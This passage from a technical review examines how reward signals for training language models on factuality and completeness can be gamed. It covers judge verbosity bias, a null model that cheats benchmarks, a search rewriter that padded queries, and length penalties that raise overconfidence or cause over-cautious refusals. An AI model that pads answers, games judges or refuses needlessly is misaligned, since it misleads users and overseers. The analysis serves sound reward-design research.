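The real shares are probably higher, because responses to the same prompt tend to win or lose together. All four responses may win on an easy prompt and lose on an obscure one, even if the average win rate is 50%.

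In both experiments, the reference answers stay at the untrained model's level. Wang and colleagues stored one answer from that model for each prompt, while Chen and colleagues had the model write a new answer each time it judged. As the policy improves, it should beat the reference more often and learn less from each win. The other reward terms then determine which responses training reinforces, and the policy can add filler without penalty as long as it keeps winning.

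The bonus can still limit how much padding degrades the answers. If padding makes some answers bad enough to lose, the group again contains both wins and losses, and the bonus favours the better answers. Chen and colleagues intended the bonus mainly as this kind of safeguard, and their policy was still far from winning every comparison at the end of training.

A designer could restore the signal by replacing the reference with a recent answer from the policy. But the new reference would contain any padding the policy had already learned, so a padded answer would no longer be at a disadvantage.

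### What instructions to the judge can achieve

Wang and colleagues' judge prompt lists helpfulness, completeness, structure, clarity and adherence to instructions as criteria. It then adds "Do not focus on factuality" and "Do not let length alone decide".

The relevance comparison can reasonably leave out factuality because another part of the reward checks the facts, but invented details can make an answer look more complete. In the reward that Wang and colleagues adapted from Chen and colleagues, the grounding term is all-or-nothing. Once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, further inventions cannot lower that term, but they might win the relevance bonus.

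The instruction about length lets the judge consider length along with other qualities, while the prompt from Chen and colleagues rules it out. Neither prompt lists what a complete answer would contain, so the judge has to work that out. Even to a judge that ignores length, extra headings, examples and background may look like better structure and greater completeness.

Models also do not always follow such instructions. In the 2025 experiments by largely the same group as Wang and colleagues, the judge was supposed to ignore accuracy but apparently still favoured the more accurate answers. Neither group reports results without the instruction about length, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

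Answering the question first, as Chen and colleagues' judge did, may help a judge detect an omission, because it has just worked out what the answer should contain. But if their judge, the untrained Llama model, has not learned why the bridge fell, its own answer will probably omit the cause too, and it may miss the same omission in the policy's answer.

The rule for ties can also matter. The prompt from Wang and colleagues includes "Treat ties as a win for Response A". Early in training, the policy's answer and the reference answer come from nearly the same model, so close comparisons should be common. The policy can then earn the bonus without improving if its answer is Response A, but if its answer is Response B, it has to look better than the reference, and adding material is an easy way to do that.

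### Winning without adding information

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) showed early on that padding could win comparisons. It defines verbosity bias as a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are not as clear, accurate or good as shorter ones. The researchers lengthened 23 answers containing numbered lists with a "repetitive list" attack, which succeeded if the judge preferred the longer version.

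Two of the three judges each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie between identical answers, but two of them usually failed to recognise that a longer answer contained nothing new. The test was small, and those judges are now old.

A year later, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that an answer could win without addressing the question. A "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark corrects for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

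The result shows that a judge can be given the question and still return a verdict unrelated to it. The researchers designed that response to cheat, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one like it.

### Do current judges still prefer padding?

Tests from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the judge and on how researchers measure its bias toward longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of answer pairs. In expansion pairs, the longer answer is an expanded version of the shorter one. In truncation pairs, the shorter answer is cut off, so the longer one is more complete. A positive score on the expansion pairs means the judge tends to prefer the longer answer.

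| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in expansion pairs |
|---|---|
| Pro, Llama and Flash | +0.24 to +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude | −0.12 |

On truncation pairs, all the judges usually preferred the complete answer, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favoured longer answers when the added text completed the answer, but not when it only expanded it. The other three tended to favour longer answers in both cases. A designer who tested only truncated answers would have missed this difference between the judges.

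*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller biases. Of the 21 judges audited, GPT-4o-mini had the largest verbosity bias on MT-Bench, at 0.010, and 17 were below 0.005. The researchers used a single set of judging instructions and one measure based on length differences, and they warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared in other settings.

The two papers measure bias differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Expansion pairs are closer to training, where a policy can expand an answer and be rewarded if the judge prefers the expanded version. A judge could show little bias across a benchmark's answers and still prefer expanded versions of the same answer.

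The judge in a reward may also be weaker than the judges in these audits. Chen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, partly to avoid running a separate model to write the reference answers. A designer would need to test the reward's own judge, with the prompt used in training, on pairs of padded and unpadded answers.

### A search system that learned to list several intents

A case from TikTok shows how a policy can exploit a relevance score in a deployed system. *CoRe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Core claim filter, describes the system. When someone searches after watching a video, a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrites the query based on what they watched. A search for "bridge" after a guitar video might become "guitar bridge repair".

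TikTok's existing relevance model provided the training signal by scoring how well a rewritten query matched various videos. The main part of the reward was roughly

average relevance to videos that users clicked / average relevance to videos that users ignored.

During a pilot deployment, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them reached the 30-token limit, while the reward and related scores kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the policy had learned to add phrases covering several things the user might have meant.

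The relevance model slightly favoured queries that shared words with a video. Clicked videos typically covered more intents than ignored ones, so a rewrite that mentioned several intents raised the ratio's numerator and hardly changed its denominator. The length limit hid part of the problem because the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, so a rewrite lost no reward for running past the limit.

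Wen and colleagues added small penalties for rewrites longer than 25 tokens and for those cut off by the limit. Together, the penalties reduce a cut-off rewrite's reward by only about 3%. The researchers then trained two versions of the model on the same week of data to measure the effect.

| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 82% | 38% |
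| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

Relevance to the clicked videos rose even though the rewrites became shorter, so the extra phrases were not needed for a high score. This was a single comparison, and the penalties may have improved the rewrites in other ways.

CoRe's relevance model scores a query against a video and does not compare two answers. The case is therefore only an analogy for pairwise judging, but the incentive could be similar. If a question is ambiguous, a policy can answer every possible interpretation, and a judge may consider the result more complete even though the person who asked usually meant only one of them.

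Wen and colleagues caught the problem by monitoring length and the share of rewrites that were cut off, neither of which the original reward included. They later added such measures to an automatic check on each week's new model. Over five months, the check rejected four of 20 models. Three of those were rejected for violating limits on such measures while their rewards were flat.

### Does adding a relevance term improve the policy?

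Amatya and colleagues first trained a policy without the relevance term. They then repeated the run with the three-part factuality reward, which includes that term, keeping the data, training budget and added weights the same. The judge preferred the new policy's answers to the untrained model's in about a third of cases. At a weight of 0.1, these preferences added about 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3.

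| Benchmark | Measure | Without the relevance term | With the relevance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Supported claims | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Biography | Factual precision | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| Biography | Precision after filtering out irrelevant claims | 31.6% | 30.1% |
| Alpaca-Fact | Supported claims | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| Alpaca-Fact | Factual precision | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Alpaca-Fact | Precision after filtering out irrelevant claims | 47.1% | 47.2% |
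| SimpleQA | Correct answers | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers | 23.7% | 23.1% |

Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the term. Precision after filtering is the most direct test in the table, because it should rise if the term discourages irrelevant claims. This precision fell slightly on biographies and hardly changed on Alpaca-Fact. The two policies also received the same grade on about 80% of the short questions.

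A lack of signal probably does not explain this result. If each response had a one-third chance of winning, about four-fifths of the groups would have contained both wins and losses, so the bonus could have affected training. But the bonus was small, and the policy learned little from any part of the reward in its 400 steps.

In the full-scale experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. Longer training may account for much of the difference between this result and that of Amatya and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained their policy for about nine times as many steps, which was long enough for training on precision alone to make its answers worse, and the relevance term prevented that decline. Amatya and colleagues' policy had barely changed without the term, so there was little decline to prevent.

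The two groups also measured different things. Chen and colleagues found their benefit in a win rate, the same kind of judgement that the relevance term rewards. With the term, their policy did slightly worse on precision and supported claims. Amatya and colleagues saw similar small declines in those measures but did not report a GPT-4o win rate for their two runs. The results are therefore compatible, and a relevance term may raise the win rate without improving any claim-based scores.

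Chen and colleagues used a different judge for testing, so the policy is less likely to have merely learned the training judge's quirks. The two judges could still favor some of the same styles, and a win rate does not measure coverage.

Wang and colleagues measured both preference and coverage. They compared two rewards. The first gave equal weight to grounding and coverage, and the second moved a tenth of the total weight from coverage to a pairwise judgement. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

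| Policy | Measure | Without the relevance term | With the relevance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Creative-writing win rate | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Creative-writing win rate | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Coverage | 0.457 | 0.461 |

The win rate rose by more than half for Qwen3-4B and doubled from a very low level for the other model, while coverage hardly changed. The pairwise term seems to have taught the policies much more about winning comparisons than about including required points. However, the coverage term had less weight in the second reward, which may have kept coverage from rising. The win rates and coverage scores also come from different tasks, and a good story has no fixed list of facts to include.

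## Can penalties, length controls or density scores repair the proxies?

Penalties and length controls can stop a reward from rising with length alone, and in some experiments they did so without making answers worse. But they don't identify which sentences a question needs, so the policy can still learn to keep short filler and drop a long, necessary explanation.

### Subtracting a penalty for each token

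The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

adjusted reward = R − λℓ,

where R is the original reward, ℓ is the number of tokens and λ is the price of a token. Text that adds nothing to R now lowers the adjusted reward.

If the reward R is reduced by a penalty of λ per token, the policy can raise its adjusted reward by writing less, even if the answer gets worse. Suppose a 400-token response answers the question and has an R of 0.9, while a 20-token response barely addresses it and has an R of 0.3. If λ is 0.002, the full answer scores 0.10 and the short one 0.26. Halving λ reverses the order, with scores of 0.50 and 0.28. The designer has to find a λ that works, and it may differ from one question to the next.

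The penalty has the most influence when the responses in a group are equally good or equally bad. If a policy can't answer a question, all four of its responses may have an R of 0, and under standard GRPO the policy learns nothing from them. With a penalty, their rewards differ only because their lengths do. Responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens then receive advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 however small λ is, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

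Li and colleagues compared several values of λ and found that length fell rapidly and task reward suffered at every value. Some researchers avoid this by penalising only correct responses. That works when a program can mark each response right or wrong, but responses to open questions can't be marked this way.

### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer than the others in its group:

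adjusted reward = R / (1 + αℓ/m),

where m is the group's mean length and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With their α of 0.33, the full answer above scores 0.55 and the brush-off 0.29. If every response has an R of 0, every adjusted reward is also 0, so a policy gains nothing by failing briefly.

The method multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer, so it needs positive rewards. A smaller factor would bring a negative reward closer to zero, and a bad response would gain by getting longer. Li and colleagues compared each response's reward-model score with a reference answer's and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They did this to make training more stable, but it also keeps the rewards positive.

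They chose α so that the adjustment would not push an average-length response with the best reward in its group below the group's mean. In a short trial at the start of training, they looked for the largest α that met this condition at least 99.9% of the time. When α was much higher, at 1.0, responses became far shorter and improved little on the starting model.

This length-adjusted reward raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. During training, answers grew at first and then shrank as the reward levelled off. Li and colleagues think the model also learns more per token from shorter responses, because less of the training signal goes to text that contributed little.

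The result is good evidence that length inflation is avoidable, but not that the answers contained more of what each question required.

### Separating length from quality

A designer can also try to remove the preference for length from the reward model itself. *ODIN* (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs jointly on human preferences, pushing one output to follow length and the other to be independent of it. It then discarded the first and used only the second as the reward. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty per token, because training estimates how much length contributes to the preference.

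*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. A second model estimates the part of the score that varies with length, and the method subtracts this estimate and a small penalty per token. The tests sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions, a plain length penalty raised accuracy from 57.9% to 58.2%. The full method raised it to 61.5% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 tokens to 258. When two other models wrote the solutions, the gain was about one percentage point.

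Separation can also fail in ways the usual check misses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction that estimates the reward typical of each length and subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, the absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction appeared to work.

That figure pools responses to different prompts, but GRPO and best-of-n sampling compare responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their earlier length preference in either direction. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers, and the four most recent did so more strongly than before the correction. Choosing the highest-scoring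 response after the correction gave mixed results, with GSM8K accuracy falling by 3.6 points in one case.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a correction based on the same statistical technique, locally weighted regression. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 39.0%. A correction fitted to one set of answers may be wrong for the answers a policy or sampler later produces.

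### Correcting the win rate

Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024 to adjust for answer length in AlpacaEval. They fit a statistical model that predicts which of two answers the judge will prefer, based on which system wrote each answer, how much the answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and use the model to estimate the win rate.

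Suppose a system's quality adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning and its longer answers add 0.6, ignoring any effect of the instruction. Its ordinary win rate is 69%, and removing the length term lowers it to 55%.

The length-controlled win rate exposed the problem with Qwen3-4B, whose uncorrected win rate rose under standard GRPO while its length-controlled win rate fell. But this metric only evaluates a finished policy unless the designer also puts it into the reward. It also can't distinguish an answer full of filler from an equally long one full of explanation unless the judge can. Lamparth and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what else changed about the answers when their length changed.

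### What survives a price per token

All these controls act on length. If the reward counts supported claims, removing a length bias does not reduce the reward for a filler claim. A length penalty does reduce it, but the policy will still keep any sentence that adds more reward per token than the penalty subtracts.

Suppose a reward gives one point for each supported claim and subtracts 0.1 for each word. The table applies this reward to sentences from the padded answer and the long complete answer about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The filler claims are certain to pass the check, and each of the two claims in the explanation has a 70% chance of passing, a figure invented for this example.

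| Sentence | Words | Expected supported claims | Net gain | Highest price at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for asking about this famous bridge. | 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| A replacement opened in 1950. | 5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.20 |
| Leon Moisseiff designed the bridge, which cost $6.4 million. | 9 | 2.0 | +1.1 | 0.22 |
| Each twist changed the airflow around the deck so that it drove the next twist harder, a process engineers call torsional flutter. | 22 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.06 |

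The penalty removes the greeting, but it also removes the explanation, which loses as much net reward as the greeting, and it keeps both pieces of filler. Lowering the penalty to 0.05 would save the explanation but increase the filler's net reward. Raising it above 0.22 would remove the filler but also the explanation, so no single value keeps the explanation and cuts the filler.

The policy could shorten the explanation to "The twisting reinforced itself." That is one claim in four words, and with a 70% chance of passing, including it still raises the expected reward when the penalty is 0.1. This may be an improvement for an engineer, but a reader who has never heard of torsional flutter loses the part about the airflow, which made the sentence an explanation.

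Rescaling also sets a minimum gain that added text must produce, as a percentage of the original reward. For a response of average length with α at 0.33, adding 10% more text reduces the multiplier by about 2.4%, so the addition must raise the original reward by more than about 2.5% to increase the rescaled reward. A reward model can score filler highly enough to meet that threshold and undervalue an explanation so much that it falls short.

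### Claims per token

A density score divides the number of supported claims by the length of the answer, so empty phrases lower it and facts raise it. Both properties seem good, but choosing between the bridge answers by density still selects the wrong one.

| Answer | Supported claims | Words | Claims per 100 words | Required points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short complete | 4 | 32 | 12.5 | 3 of 3 |
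| Padded | 12 | 85 | 14.1 | 1 of 3 |
| Long complete | 11 | 107 | 10.3 | 3 of 3 |

Adding a sentence raises an answer's density whenever the sentence is denser than the answer's average. Claims about dates, names and prices take fewer words than claims about causes. Deleting the sentence about the airflow from the long complete answer raises the answer's density from 10.3 to 10.6, even though that sentence is required.

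The average also acts as a moving threshold. Every dense piece of filler raises it, which makes the explanation look worse by comparison. A fixed penalty would at least keep the threshold for the explanation the same.

Density can also favor short answers that say too little, which is the problem richness proxies were supposed to solve. "The bridge collapsed in 1940" makes one claim in five words, or 20 per 100 words, and scores higher than all three answers. A designer could require a minimum number of claims, but the policy could meet the minimum with filler.

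There is little direct evidence on how density behaves as a reward. When Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma-2b with FactAlign, its answers became denser in claims but scored lower on accuracy. FactAlign doesn't reward density, though, so this shows only that denser answers can be less accurate. The closest experiment is the win-rate reward Wang and colleagues tried in 2025, but it used a judge's impression of information density rather than a ratio.

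### Where the pressure goes after a length penalty

Removing one bias from a reward leaves others that the policy can still exploit. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that makes the policy shift towards another feature the reward wrongly favours, without improving the true quality of its answers.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training small added weights with GRPO for 600 steps on general instructions. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran each setting with four random seeds.

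They then asked the policies 1,000 trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Discrimination in the table is the chance that a policy gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
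|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty cut length by 17%, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused the change. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

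Lamparth and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Hedging adds words, and the stronger penalty deducts 0.8 points for a ten-token caveat. Reward models also tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, even when the hedged answer is correct. A policy can therefore raise its reward by dropping caveats.

The experiment didn't test that explanation directly, and it may account for only part of the harm. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only four, so the penalty may have damaged the policy's recall in a way that has little to do with confidence. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the changes in confidence and accuracy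 were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one training set.

A length penalty can make policies too cautious as well as overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who re-tested the penalty from Singhal and colleagues' experiments and found policies drifting into over-cautious refusals. These effects are nearly opposite, so which one occurs seems to depend on the models involved.

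A length penalty could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO experiment, however, the policies did not become significantly more likely to change an answer when a user objected to it.

The paper also proves that some common tests can't detect substitution. One is a reward-model benchmark, which scores a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward, correction and benchmark but different starting policies. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up a new bias, one picks up a new bias without improving, and one gets worse. The benchmark gives the same result in all four cases, even if it includes the true quality of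 every response.

The remedy is to train or sample with the corrected reward, then measure the outputs' true quality and traits the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve had reported improvements in the resulting policies, so many of these corrections may well be useful, but their side effects are unknown.

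For richness proxies, the most worrying substitution would be short filler in place of length. Lamparth and colleagues did not look for this, since they measured neither claims nor coverage. The worked example above gives a reason to expect it when the reward also counts claims.

### Filtering out irrelevant claims first

The repairs so far don't account for relevance. A designer could have a model label each supported claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and count only the relevant ones. This works well in the bridge example. Only one of the padded answer's 12 claims, the date, helps to answer when and why the bridge fell, so its count drops to 1, while the short complete answer keeps all 4 of its claims.

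Amatya and colleagues used this filter to re-score finished answers. In their audit of 300 claims, about half of which the filter had kept and half removed, two of the paper's authors also judged relevance. They did not see the filter's verdicts and treated every claim as true. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

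The filter lets almost no filler through, but nearly half of what it removes is relevant. The true share could be higher, because the annotators agreed to choose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure.

On Alpaca-Fact, the filter removed about 4 of the 20 supported claims in the untrained Llama model's average answer. If 45% of the removed claims were relevant, the filter discarded about 1.8 useful claims per answer, or roughly one in ten supported claims. This estimate assumes that the error rate in the balanced sample also holds for supported claims on this benchmark.

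A loss of one in ten might be tolerable in a reward if the mistakes were random. It would do more harm if the filter kept rejecting the same kind of content, because the policy would learn to leave that content out. For example, a claim that the bridge's deck was shallow and narrow looks irrelevant when read alone. It matters because such a deck resists twisting poorly, but a filter that judges claims one at a time could miss the connection.

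Even with a perfect filter, the score would still be a count of the claims that passed it. An answer that made six relevant claims about the twisting but never gave the date would score 6, while the short, complete answer would still score 4.

SAFE, a claim-checking procedure that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, includes a relevance check. Song and colleagues argued that this check discarded too many verifiable claims. Partly in response, they designed VeriScore, which credits supported claims whether or not they are relevant.

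Amatya and colleagues list a reward for relevant, supported claims as future work, and none of the five methods they reproduced was designed around one. FactAlign comes closest because it labels its training responses with SAFE scores. If its developers kept SAFE's relevance check, they have already trained on a count that excludes irrelevant claims, but they haven't shown what the exclusion contributed. Showing this would take two training runs that differ only in the relevance check, and a count of the required points in each policy's answers.

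## Do question-specific checklists separate information from padding?

A checklist names the points that one question requires, so text that matches none of them earns no credit. In the experiments so far, policies trained on checklists usually covered more of those points than policies trained on richness proxies. But a checklist alone doesn't penalise extra text, so most of the designs that use one also control length.

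### Vital facts and a length allowance

Evaluators of search systems used checklists long before reward designers did. The organisers of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted to test systems on questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which have no single correct answer. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 such questions and eight systems.

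1. An assessor reads all the systems' responses, along with a definition by the question's author, and lists "information nuggets". A nugget is a fact for which the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether a response contains it.
2. The assessor marks some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition must include them.
3. The assessor marks which nuggets each response contains. A response that repeats a nugget gets credit for it only once.

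Recall is the share of vital nuggets that a response contains. Voorhees could not use recall alone, because a system that returned the whole document collection would have scored perfectly on every question. True precision requires a count of all the facts in a response, which assessors could not practically list, so she used length as a rough substitute. Each nugget in the response, vital or not, adds 100 non-space characters to the response's allowance. Precision is 1 if the response fits within its allowance. Otherwise it is the allowance divided by the response's length.

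The final score combines precision P and recall R as

26PR / (25P + R),

which treats recall as five times as important as precision.

Suppose an assessor marks the three required points about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse as vital, and the slipped cable band as worthwhile but not vital.

| Answer | Characters | Vital nuggets | Other nuggets | Allowance | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
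| Short complete | 152 | 3 | 0 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 430 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Long complete | 484 | 3 | 1 | 400 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Unlike length, claim counts and density, this score puts both complete answers far above the padded one. It also passes the deletion test on the padded answer, because removing the opening thank-you raises the score slightly and removing the date reduces it to 0.

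But the score penalizes length only weakly. A complete answer of 1,500 characters, five times its allowance, would still score 0.87. Voorhees called the weight of five arbitrary. When she gave precision more weight, a terse system averaging about 165 characters per response rose to the top of the ranking.

Two assessors judged each response, each using their own lists. Their scores for the best system differed (0.688 and 0.757), but they ranked the eight systems in the same order except for one pair with nearly equal scores. That is reassuring for a benchmark, which averages over many questions. But training compares individual answers to the same question, so a disagreement about a single vital nugget can change which answer scores higher.

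Definition questions became part of the main task in 2003, according to NIST's *Overview* of that year's question-answering track. In *Nuggeteer*, Marton and Radul (2006) counted 207 vital nuggets and 210 "okay" ones in that year's 50 questions. They also reproduced a later list, for the physicist Enrico Fermi, that shows how much these labels depend on the assessor. It marks the fact that he called the atomic bomb an evil thing as vital, but the fact that he achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction as only okay.

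Language models can now do the assessors' work. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a system in which models write the nuggets and check responses against them. Its instructions, published in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), call for at most 30 nuggets without redundancy, and then for a label of vital or okay on each. They also favor nuggets with "more interesting information", although the question may not require the more interesting facts. Automation makes it practical to write checklists for thousands of training prompts.

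### Building and scoring a rubric

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues trained policies on question-specific checklists, which they call rubrics. They built one for each of their 4,000 training prompts and each test question.

1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric independently. It contains a one-sentence summary of a complete answer and a list of points, each marked required or optional. If the prompt has a reference document, each point cites evidence from it.
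2. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the two lists. It removes duplicates, keeps every distinct factual idea, and marks a point as required if either list did.
3. The merged rubric keeps at most 25 points, in order of importance.

Merging makes the rubric less likely to omit something important. But it also makes rubrics longer, and a point becomes required even if only one of the two models marked it as essential. Half of the training prompts came without a document, so the writers had no reference evidence for them, and an error could become a required point.

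A judge model then labels every sentence in each response as supported or not and marks each rubric point as covered or missing. Coverage gives priority to the required points.

- If any required point is missing, coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points in the response.
- If all the required points are present, coverage is 0.8 plus 0.2 times the share of optional points.

A response that covers two of three required points therefore scores 0.53 whether it covers every optional point or none.

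Wang and colleagues compared five rewards. In the formulas below, G is 0 if any sentence in the response is unsupported or contradicted, and 1 otherwise. F is the number of supported sentences, C is coverage, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the untrained model. The last three columns show each reward for the bridge answers, with the three vital nuggets as required points and the cable band as the only optional one. The calculations use natural logarithms and a hypothetical judge that prefers both complete answers, but not the padded one, to the untrained model's response.

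| Reward | Formula | Short complete | Padded | Long complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding only | G | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proxy | G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1W | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 0.92 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Rubric only | C | 0.80 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Under the proxy reward, the padded answer ties with the short complete one. The judge rejected the padded answer, but its ten supported sentences make up for the lost bonus. The padded answer comes last by a wide margin under all three rewards that include the rubric.

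The combined reward still tends to be higher for cautious answers. If the long complete answer contained one invented detail, its reward would fall from 1.00 to 0.50, below the 0.61 for the padded answer. The rubric has more influence when every response in a group contains an error, as often happens with small models. G is then 0 for all of them, so the grounding-only reward gives no signal, while the combined reward is still higher for responses that cover more points. Multiplying grounding by coverage removes this signal, and Wang and colleagues report that it did worse on tasks unlike the training prompts, but they give no figures.

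### What the five rewards produced

The table gives the main results for both models. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence. Grounding, coverage and sentence counts are averages over four benchmarks: FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and FActScore biographies written with and without the person's Wikipedia article. CL-bench, which also uses checklists, tests whether a model can learn from material in the prompt. The creative-writing win rates are against a fixed baseline model.

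| Model | Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Proxy | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Grounding and rubric | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
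| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None (untrained) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Grounding only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Proxy | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Grounding and rubric | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
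| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

On Qwen3-4B, the proxy policy wrote more factual sentences than the untrained model but had lower coverage. The combined reward raised coverage to 0.499 and grounding from 21.4% to 27.3%. It was the only reward that improved grounding, coverage and both outside tests on both models.

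Grounding improved less under the combined reward than under the proxy. The rubric-only results show why the grounding term is necessary. With no penalty for unsupported sentences, the rubric-only policies had the highest coverage, but they wrote about twice as many sentences as the untrained models, and fewer of their answers were fully supported.

On DeepSeek, the proxy failed in the opposite way. The policy wrote half as many sentences instead of adding more, and coverage fell as the answers got shorter. The supported-sentence bonus was apparently too weak to offset the grounding term, which encourages short answers.

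### The effect of one benchmark

The Qwen averages depend heavily on the biographies written without a source document, where coverage collapsed under every reward. Wang and colleagues set this benchmark aside in their discussion because it mainly tests what the model already knows about each person.

The collapse is strange, though, because the rubric-only reward should encourage a policy to maintain its coverage. The untrained DeepSeek model, which is twice the size, scored only 0.05 on this benchmark. The untrained Qwen model's 0.39 may therefore be the odd figure, perhaps because the researchers tested it differently.

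The next table recalculates the averages without that benchmark.

| Reward | Qwen coverage | Qwen sentences | DeepSeek coverage | DeepSeek sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.48 | 16.2 | 0.47 | 21.3 |
| Grounding only | 0.43 | 13.0 | 0.29 | 10.2 |
| Proxy | 0.55 | 21.3 | 0.21 | 10.3 |
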